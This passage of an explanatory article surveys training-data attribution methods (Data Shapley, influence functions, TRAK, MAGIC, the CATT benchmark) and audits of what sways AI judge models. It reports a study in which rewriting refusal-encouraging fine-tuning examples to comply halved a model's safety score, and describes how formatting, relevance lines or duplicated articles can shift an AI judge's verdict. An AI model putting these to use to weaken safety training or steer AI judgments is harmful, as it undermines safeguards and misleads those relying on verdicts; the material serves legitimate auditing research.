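Banzhaf values are also convenient to estimate. We train models on random subsets of the data, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each example. An example's score is the average performance of the models trained with it minus the average of those trained without it, so every training run helps to score every example.

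### Keeping score during a single training run

Retraining a large language model many times is infeasible, and the resulting scores would describe the training procedure in general rather than the particular model people use. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced in-run Data Shapley, which calculates the scores while the model trains.

At each training step, the software takes a small batch of examples, computes how the weights should change to predict them better, and adjusts the weights slightly. In-run Data Shapley treats each step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and v(S) is how much the step would have reduced the model's error on a chosen validation example if it had used only the examples in S. An example's total score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps in which it appeared.

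Since each step is small, a linear approximation is usually close. An example's score for one step is then

learning rate × (gradient of the validation error · gradient of the example's error)

where the learning rate sets the size of the step and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) scores 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, because learning from it also helps with the validation example. One with gradient (−1, 1) scores −0.1.

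On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the linear approximation of the change in error at each step was generally within 10% of the true value. A second-order version, which accounts for interactions within a batch, was within 4%. With enough memory, the fastest version takes about as long as ordinary training.

In-run Data Shapley measures how much an example helped at the moments when this model learned from it, whereas the original Data Shapley compares models trained with and without the example, averaged over many possible training sets. If the inspection report and the news article about the bridge were equally informative and both in the training data, the original method would give them the same score. In-run scores would probably favour whichever came up first, because the model would have less left to learn from the second. In-run scores also leave out how the model would have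 developed afterwards without the example, since every step starts from the weights that the full training data produced.

The results are still useful for cleaning data. About 16% of the training texts had negative scores, even though they came from the Pile, a collection its makers had already filtered. Removing those texts made training noticeably faster. General text contributed most early in training, and text on the topic of the validation example mattered more later.

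### The dispute over selecting data

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that picking the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples out of 10,000 can be no better than picking 1,000 at random, even though the scores are meant to measure how useful each example is.

Their argument starts from the fact that very different value functions can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a test covers three topics equally and three sources supply the training data. In one case, each source covers its own topic. In the other, sources 1 and 2 both cover the first two topics and source 3 covers the third. These are the resulting accuracies:

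| Sources used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 overlap | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. Someone limited to two sources can pick any pair in the first case but must include source 3 in the second, and can't tell from the scores which case applies.

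Their theorem generalizes this to any test that uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two datasets is better. Across all possible value functions, such a test has a lowest rate of correctly choosing the first dataset and a lowest rate of correctly choosing the second. The sum of these two rates can't exceed 1, which a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores, so resistance to noise doesn't help here.

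This is a worst case over every possible value function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing the examples with the highest scores is optimal in some situations. One is when the data mixes good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the value, and we select exactly as many examples as there are good ones. Another is when the value function has the form v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), where each example in S adds a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. Overlapping sources don't fit this form, and they are common in web text. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites findings that 3–14% of the tokens in some web collections appear in nearly identical form in several documents.

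The experiments fit the theory. Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for logistic regression, a simple classifier, from 40,000 training runs per dataset, and compared the top-scoring examples with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the top-scoring examples did slightly better or worse than an average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, the top-scoring examples came close to the best random subset or beat it. The main comparison measured accuracy on the same validation data used to compute the scores. This should have favoured Data Shapley, which makes its failure on clean data stronger evidence.

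The 2026 reply, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accepts that taking the top scores can fail and proposes a different selection rule, called NASH. Instead of one score for overall accuracy, each training example gets a separate Shapley value for every validation example. This needs no extra training runs, because each trained model already shows which validation examples it gets right. NASH then builds up a set of training examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces

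Σ over validation examples of exp(−λ × total)

where "total" is the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values for that validation example, and λ is a setting that controls how quickly extra help stops counting. A validation example that the model probably gets right already adds little to the sum, so NASH looks for training examples that help with the others.

In the case with overlap, sources 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2 on the first two topics, and source 3 has a value of 1 on the third. With λ = 1 and one validation example per topic, sources 1 and 2 together give 0.37 + 0.37 + 1 = 1.74, while sources 1 and 3 give 0.61 + 0.61 + 0.37 = 1.58. NASH therefore chooses source 1 or 2 first and then source 3. Without overlap, every pair gives 1.74, which is also correct. NASH avoids the problem in the 2024 example because it uses each source's value on each topic, which is lost when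 the values are averaged into overall scores.

Its theoretical guarantee assumes that if a training example helps with a validation example when added to some subsets, it never hurts when added to others. In a check on one dataset, at most 0.16% of any training example's sampled contributions violated this assumption. This is probably weak evidence for the assumption. Adding one example rarely changes a prediction, so most of the contributions were likely zero and couldn't have violated it.

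The smaller experiments used 200 training and 2,000 validation examples. The larger ones fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on sets of 2,490 to 8,530 examples. In the main experiments, NASH beat both random selection and choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values at every selection size. It was also ahead when the researchers added wrong labels. Once the Shapley values are available, NASH takes about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 examples out of 20,000. But NASH is designed to raise validation accuracy, and the paper uses the same measure to evaluate the selections, so the advantage on new data could be smaller.

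### How far this reaches for language models

According to the paper, those fine-tuning experiments match the largest scale in related research. Even they used a faster method to estimate the results of retraining, rather than retraining the language model for every subset. For pretraining language models, which uses far more text, in-run scores are the practical option, and the published demonstration is on GPT-2.

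Scoring a few large sources is easier than scoring millions of examples. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for valuing sources of preference data. This data consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and developers use it to make a model's answers more helpful or safer. With ten sources, the method trains ten models, one per source, instead of the 1,023 that the direct method would train, one for each non-empty combination of sources.

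It relies on a property of a family of training methods that includes direct preference optimization (DPO). If we train on one source after another and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the changes in log-probability add up. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two responses. Training on source 1 alone makes the first response twice as likely as the second, and training on source 2 alone makes it three times as likely. Training on both, in either order, makes it six times as likely. We can therefore work out how a model trained on any combination of sources would rank a set of responses without training that model. We still have to evaluate all 1,024 combinations to get exact Shapley values, but that takes far less computation than training on each one.

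Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the sums are approximate. Training on the sources in turn also gives copies more weight than training on all of them at once. If source 2 were an exact copy of source 1, training on them in turn would make the first response four times as likely, whereas pooling them would make it only twice as likely. A publisher of duplicated preference data could therefore look more influential under this method than it would be in a model trained on the pooled data. Tamine and colleagues also found that a source's value changes with the reward model, a separate model that grades the responses.

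### Overall performance and single judgments

Because Shapley values are additive, a training example's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual validation examples. It can therefore have a high overall value but no effect on the verdict about the bridge. In Ghorbani and Zou's study, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, but that doesn't show whether its records helped or harmed the prediction for any particular patient.

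Even for a single test case, valuing data is different from explaining the model's answer if v(S) measures correctness. Suppose the nearest-neighbour model from before, with K = 1, gets the test case wrong because the nearest example has the wrong label, while the other two have the right one. Scored by correctness, the nearest example has a value of −2/3 and the others have 1/3 each. If v(S) is instead 1 whenever the model trained on S gives the same answer as the model trained on all the data, the nearest example gets 1 and the others get 0. The first set of scores is the one needed for cleaning the data, but tracing where the answer came from requires the second.

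In-run Data Shapley can also target one answer from one model, but only if we choose that answer before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs its validation data by then. The official asks about the bridge after training has finished, which is too late to use the method on that training run.

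## Estimating the effect of training examples without retraining

Influence functions work for questions chosen after training, because they need only the finished model and its training data. They measure the rate at which the model's answer would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight, and use that rate to predict the effect of deleting the example.

### Deriving the influence function

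The *loss* L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts a training example z. For language models it is usually cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in z. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples. If we give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, the parameters should instead minimize

(1/n) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

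At a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Raising ε from 0 adds a small multiple of the example's gradient, ∇L(z, θ), so the parameters have to move to bring the total back to zero. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a matrix that records how the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes. The movement per unit of ε is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Let f be the quantity we want to explain, called the query, such as the log-probability of "close". Its change per unit of ε is the influence function:

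df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost term, the example's gradient, describes how strongly and in which direction the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where moving them would sharply raise the training loss. The query's gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the answer. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in f is then (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

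### What the straight line misses

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 4. To predict how deleting the 10 changes the mean, we set f = θ, so the query's gradient is 1. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The predicted change is 1/4 × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

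If the 10 has weight w and the other numbers have weight 1, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). As w falls from 1, the mean at first drops at a rate of 1.5 per unit of weight, but the rate has risen to 2.67 by the time w reaches 0. The influence function uses the starting rate all the way. (In terms of the formula, deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the Hessian, and −1.5/0.75 = −2.)

This error is tiny for single deletions from large datasets. With 1,000 numbers, deleting one changes the mean by 1000/999 times the estimate. The error is larger for groups. For example, deleting any half of the numbers changes the mean by twice the estimate.

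The estimates can fail in a worse way for neural networks. Suppose the inspection report and the news article were both in the judge model's training data. Once the model confidently predicts the finding about the cracks, it has little left to learn from either document, so both gradients are small. Their small scores add up to a small predicted effect, but deleting both documents might remove the finding from the model altogether.

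The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) warn in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that for these networks, influence functions match actual retraining poorly. They say the estimate instead approximates, roughly, how the trained model would respond to an adjustment that keeps it close to its current state. They checked their scores against this local response and left open how well it captures what happens in training.

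### Making the Hessian manageable

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC then corrects its estimates of how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

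Besides the inverse Hessian, the method needs a gradient for every training text that might have mattered, which takes a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues handled dozens of queries in each pass over the data, but could still search only a fraction of the pretraining text. They found that influence was usually spread over many texts. In larger models, the most influential texts tended to share a theme with the query, while in smaller models they often shared only words. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's, which may reflect a limitation of the method or of the models themselves.

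TRAK avoids the full Hessian by treating the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. For each training document, it computes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct tokens, log(p/(1 − p)), and uses a random projection to compress it to a few thousand numbers. Calling the compressed gradients φ, the score of document d for query q is

(1 − p̄) × φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_d

where Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the documents, so ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian, and p̄ is the average probability the model gives to the document's tokens. TRAK can also average the scores over several trained models.

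The compression saves a lot of time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed both methods on a 4-billion-parameter model with 200 queries. With 500 candidate documents, TRAK took about 20 minutes on one GPU and EK-FAC took nearly three hours. With 5,000 documents, TRAK took 2.7 hours and EK-FAC took 39, though that EK-FAC run also produced a score for every token.

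### Following the training run

Another approach, TracIn, uses several checkpoints saved during training. At each one, it multiplies the query's gradient by the example's gradient and the learning rate, then adds up the results across checkpoints. This is nearly the same product that in-run Data Shapley uses, and it also ignores how later training changes an example's effect.

A fuller version tracks those changes. If the model had skipped example z at step s of T, the final loss on the query would change by roughly

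ηₛ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [ Π (I − ηₜHₜ) ] ∇L(z, θₛ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, Hₜ is the Hessian for that step's batch, and the product covers all the steps after s. Each factor shows how much of the example's effect survives one more step. In the model that learns a mean, H is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9. After 20 more steps, only 12% is left.

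This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that carries momentum from one step to the next and rescales the change in each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. To test it, they left an example out of a single update, reran the rest of the training unchanged, and measured the effect. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

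The remaining error comes mostly from linearization. Each training step adds a little, so the estimates get worse at high learning rates and for examples the model saw long before the end of training. For a small image network at the highest learning rate, the correlation was only 0.09 even with the correction.

### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the influence function exactly, with no approximate Hessian. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. They then apply backpropagation to the whole training run:

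1. Compute how the query depends on the final parameters.
2. Go back one step. Work out how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the query, and add this to the example's score.
3. Work out how the query depends on the parameters before that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training.

This requires every intermediate model, in reverse order, and there are far too many to store. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose which demonstrations to collect for imitation learning, explains that the software saves only some checkpoints and rebuilds each missing model by rerunning training from the previous checkpoint. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

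Ilyas and Engstrom measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results after random deletions of training examples. In their tests, each deletion removed 1% of the examples and required a new training run. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a small language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

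The comparison slightly favors MAGIC because it tests predictions of what one particular training run would have done. MAGIC makes that kind of prediction, while the older methods predict how a training procedure behaves on average. However, an auditor usually wants to know about a particular run.

MAGIC computes the slope exactly, but predicting from a slope assumes that effects are linear, so it would still predict −1.5 for the four numbers. Its scores get worse as the deletions grow towards 20% of the data. It also works only if small changes in the examples' weights have smoothly varying effects, which is not true of many standard training recipes. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis, but then the examples in those steps get no score.

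As with prompts, random deletions are a weak test of how well a method handles duplicated facts. Deleting a random 1% of the training examples removes both copies of a fact only about once in 10,000 tries, so MAGIC's score of 0.97 is little evidence that it could predict the effect of deleting the inspection report and the news article together.

### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training, or replay, for each query, so 500 queries take 500 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by replaying mixtures of queries. The derivatives form a table with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Because derivatives add up, replaying query 1's gradient plus twice query 2's gives row 1 plus twice row 2. After a limited number of such replays, each paired with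 one extra forward pass, the method estimates every row as the closest combination of the measured mixtures.

The best mixtures depend on the goal. An algorithm called MAGE chooses them to reproduce the table with the smallest total error, which favours queries with large influences. SPELL gives all queries equal importance, which suits the linear datamodeling score. These are the scores for 500 queries when 1% of the data is deleted:

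| Model and method | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | – |
| Image classifier, MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | – |
| Image classifier, MAGIC | – | – | 0.91 |
| Small language model, SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | – |
| Small language model, MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 | – |
| Small language model, MAGIC | – | – | 0.995 |

With a fifth of the replays, SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score. That may be enough to look for patterns across many answers. For a single disputed verdict, it makes more sense to spend the compute on exact replays of that verdict. (Gunn's deletion scheme, described earlier, instead does most of its computation before anyone chooses a query.)

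### Removing or adding the top-ranked examples

A more direct test is to delete the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and see whether the model changes more than it does after random deletions. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *From Behavior to Provenance*, using a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of how it was generated, and measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the 5% of tasks ranked most influential lowered performance by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5%. Removing the top 10% did no more damage than removing the top 5%, so these small differences may be partly noise.

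They also used their records to compare how well TracIn and the influence function identified the tasks that had taught the model to rely on misleading shortcuts. TracIn's top-ranked tasks included more with built-in shortcuts, but removing the influence function's top-ranked tasks changed the model's behaviour more. As with passages in a prompt, the examples that look most relevant may not be the ones the model depends on.

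Retraining a large model for every test is impractical, so some researchers use the *tail-patch score*. They give the finished model one more training step on the examples an attribution method ranked highest, then measure how much the probability of the original output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to test a method called DABGO. DABGO trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training texts by how differently the two copies predict them.

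In a small model trained on Wikipedia, a step on DABGO's top ten texts changed the probability of the output by 78% on average. The change was 57% for texts chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching search formula, and 9% for random texts. When models were retrained without the top-ranked texts for four outputs from a second model, trained on literature, removing DABGO's choices again had the largest effect.

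The tail-patch score measures what happens when the model is trained on a text again, which can differ from what would have happened if it had never been trained on that text. It counts rises and falls in the output's probability equally, so a text that makes the output less likely can also score well. The score may also favour DABGO, because both rely on small updates to the finished model.

### Planted facts: the CATT benchmark

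In a fourth kind of test, researchers teach a model invented facts so that they know which documents it could have learned them from. Earlier tests of this kind gave conflicting results on whether influence methods beat word matching, and they differed in too many ways for researchers to tell why. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one property of the training data at a time.

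Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, was fine-tuned on two kinds of facts. In the first kind, an invented function always returns the same invented symbol. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents about these facts in seven styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet, and none used the wording of the test question, "The output of … is". The second kind is a rule for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whatever its other properties. The test questions for these rules used different nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

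The main experiments used 50 facts, each with 1 to 50 documents. In one version, the researchers also added a distractor for every document about a function. Each distractor was a single line worded exactly like the test question, with the same answer but about a different function.

The score is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

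| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents | Functions, 50 documents plus distractors | Queue rules, 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Much of TRAK's drop from 0.88 to 0.07 comes from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers per gradient, TRAK still finds half of the documents.

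The failure with distractors has a different cause. TRAK multiplies each score by 1 − p̄, which is small for documents the model has memorized. The model had memorized the real documents but predicted the distractors poorly, so this factor was about 20 to 30 times as large for the distractors. That difference was enough to rank a distractor first for every query.

Other methods have a similar problem within documents. For a single token, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key token with probability 0.99, that token's loss gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. When the loss is averaged over the document, the gradients of the more than 200 other tokens then outweigh it.

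Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, a simple method that multiplies the two gradients found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points. On the queue rules, which remained difficult, EK-FAC's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

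BM25's success does not mean that word matching measures influence. Yu and colleagues point out that matching is easy here because the invented function names and the properties in the rules appear in both the documents and the questions. BM25 also does not use the model, so its ranking would be the same if the model had learned nothing.

CATT's measure has a related weakness, because it counts every document that states the fact as a right answer. With 50 documents per fact, deleting any one of them would probably change nothing, so a low score for each could be an accurate estimate of its individual effect. Ranking documents about other functions above them is still a mistake, but CATT tests whether a method finds documents that support the fact more directly than it tests whether the method measures how much the model's output depends on each one. The fine-tuned models were also unusual.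 The three that the researchers checked scored between 20% and 34% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 50% before fine-tuning.

In a separate experiment on an existing benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues tested whether the model depended on the top-ranked documents by deleting them and retraining. With the largest deletions, switching to the log-odds gradient increased the loss of accuracy on those facts from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the new gradient and the token selection together increased it from 30% to 46%. With the log-odds gradient already in use, selecting the top ten tokens changed the loss of accuracy by at most six points in either direction. The log-odds gradient therefore looks like a general improvement, while the best number of tokens probably depends on how widely a document's evidence is spread.

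### Rewriting influential examples

If a method finds the examples behind a behaviour, deleting them should weaken the behaviour and giving them more weight should strengthen it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour tested was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

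The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the 2.5% that should encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They then kept the questions in these examples and rewrote the responses. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

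A test on refusing harmful requests gave similar results. On one set of requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.84, where higher is safer. The researchers then took the training examples that should most encourage refusal and rewrote their responses to comply, which lowered the score to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. Deleting the same influential examples lowered it only to 0.83, and doubling their weight, which should have raised the score, lowered it to 0.82. On another set of requests, where the original model scored 0.79, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting influential ones (to 0.35 and 0.33, respectively).

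Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find good places to intervene even when deletion has little effect. This is useful for someone who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show that the scores accurately estimate counterfactual contribution. Rewriting an example adds evidence for the opposite behaviour, just as changing the bridge's inspection report to state that the supports are sound does more than removing the report. Deletion may have little effect because the remaining examples train the same behaviour.

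### Using attribution to choose pretraining data

In November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents describes one training run, and the model may gain nothing more from the documents that helped it most. The paper therefore proposes that researchers find what the influential documents have in common, turn that into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on new text. The rule should beat less compute-intensive methods, such as a simple quality classifier, when both have the same total compute, including the compute spent on finding the rule.

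One of their examples is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace a small model's toxic language to its training data. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. High scores went to toxic passages, but also to common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. As in CATT, whole documents were too coarse a unit. When the researchers instead penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

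Even this success doesn't meet the proposed standard. Coalson and colleagues reused the selected tokens on the same collection of text, so nobody knows whether the rule would work on a different one. It is also unknown whether a classifier that needs little compute would do as well once the compute for EK-FAC is included in the comparison. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments, but they say they would be proved wrong if, on new data, attribution-based rules failed to beat the methods that need less compute.

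That standard suits developers who are deciding what to train on next. It is less useful to the official, because a rule can improve the next model without showing which documents led the current model to answer "close". Matlin and colleagues also point out that a rule can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

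## Auditing what persuades an AI and what an AI uses to persuade people

Even if nobody can trace a verdict back to the judge model's training data, the official can test what changes the finished model's verdict. These tests matter most when somebody has a stake in the answer. A contractor who hopes to repair the bridge might submit a report, publish an article, or pay for a second article that repeats the first, and an audit can show which of these would change the verdict. Similar methods can test what persuades people when an AI is making the argument, though this is harder.

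### How to run the audit

The auditor starts with a neutral question, worded in several ways because a leading question can shift the answer by itself. The rest is a series of comparisons that each change one thing:

1. Ask the question with no sources, then with one source.
2. Add the same source to a realistic mix of others.
3. Swap the order of the sources.
4. Keep the facts and change the style.
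5. Keep the text and change the named author.
6. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as thanking the reader at the end, and use its effect as a yardstick for the others.

In the bridge case, the inspection report raised the probability of "close" from 0.20 to 0.80. Suppose the probability stays at 0.80 when the auditor replaces the inspectors' name with an anonymous blogger's, but rises to 0.88 when the auditor adds bullet points. The model then gives more weight to formatting than to who found the cracks, which a single score for the report would not show.

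### Paragraph win rates

An early audit of this kind came from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web pages that disagreed on yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model one paragraph from each side and told it to answer using only that text. A paragraph's *win rate* is

(pairings in which the model gives the paragraph's answer) / (all its pairings)

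Each paragraph faced at least five opposing paragraphs, once in each order. If a paragraph for closing the bridge faced five against closing it, and the model answered "close" in seven of the ten runs, the paragraph's win rate would be 0.7.

A win rate doesn't measure a paragraph's counterfactual contribution, because it is calculated only from runs that include the paragraph. If the model favoured closing bridges so strongly that it answered "close" in 90% of pairings, even a weak paragraph for closing could have a win rate of 0.9. Win rates are therefore safest to compare between paragraphs that take the same side on the same question. Wan and colleagues balanced their data so that a model's lean towards one answer would affect convincing and unconvincing paragraphs equally.

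They also edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that made the paragraph look more relevant raised the win rate substantially, even one that only added an opening line saying which question the text was about.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, but the ratings correlated only weakly with the win rates. An auditor therefore can't replace the reruns by asking models for ratings. The study used models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, but what much newer models said they relied on, as described earlier, was also a poor guide to what had influenced them.

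### Several arguments at once

Real prompts usually contain more than two sources. In MILLSTONE, Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 contested issues and about a thousand human-written arguments from an Encyclopedia Britannica website. They gave models arguments in random order, either all for one side, split three to one, or split evenly.

With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. Mixed sets had less predictable effects. Three arguments in favour and one against led to 93% support, but three against and one in favour led to only 59% opposition.

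A single dissenting argument sometimes had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, every time when it saw only arguments against the law, but only 7% of the time when one argument for the law was included. For eight of the nine models, a lone dissenting argument moved the answer by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. However, the mixed sets contain three arguments for the majority side and the one-sided sets may contain more, so the dissenting argument may not be the only difference between them.

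Arguments can also backfire. Arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B about 12 points more likely to support a ban. An audit should therefore report the direction of each shift as well as its size. (Triedman and Shmatikov combine the shifts into an "open-mindedness" score, but their formula and their worked example define a shift differently, so the shifts themselves are safer to use.)

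Results for one model only roughly predict results for another. The median correlation between two models' responses to the same arguments was 0.72 within a model family and 0.51 across families.

### Advocates in court

In a court case the judge hears both sides, and one advocate may be better than the other. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocate models to the two sides at random, so an advocate should win half the time if the quality of its submissions makes no difference. They define a judge model's *persuadability* for a pair of advocates as

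|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the better advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. Part of this is noise. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that tossed a coin would appear to favour one advocate about 54% of the time, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead.

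A low score can mean that the judge has formed its own view or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish between these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the case without arguments, then gave it one argument for the other side. They presented the argument once in a fresh prompt and once as a reply to the judge's first answer.

| Judge model | Better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Changed its decision, fresh prompt | Changed its decision, as a reply |
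|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5-nano looks the hardest to persuade when it is shown both sides, but it is usually persuaded when it is shown only one. Gemini keeps its position in both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is five times as likely to be persuaded when the argument comes as a reply to its own answer as when it comes in a fresh prompt, so an audit that used only fresh prompts would miss most of the effect.

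Suttle and Lillis also looked at what the winning submissions had in common. The number of arguments was significantly related to winning in eight of the 20 judge set-ups, five of which favoured the side with more arguments and three the side with fewer. These preferences may partly reflect which model wrote the submissions. Claude made the most arguments per submission and Gemini the fewest, so a Gemini judge that seems to favour short lists may be favouring Gemini's writing. Arguments are also hard to count, and two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions.

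The results for types of argument have a similar problem. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But as Suttle and Lillis point out, advocates may appeal to a law's purpose when its text is against them.

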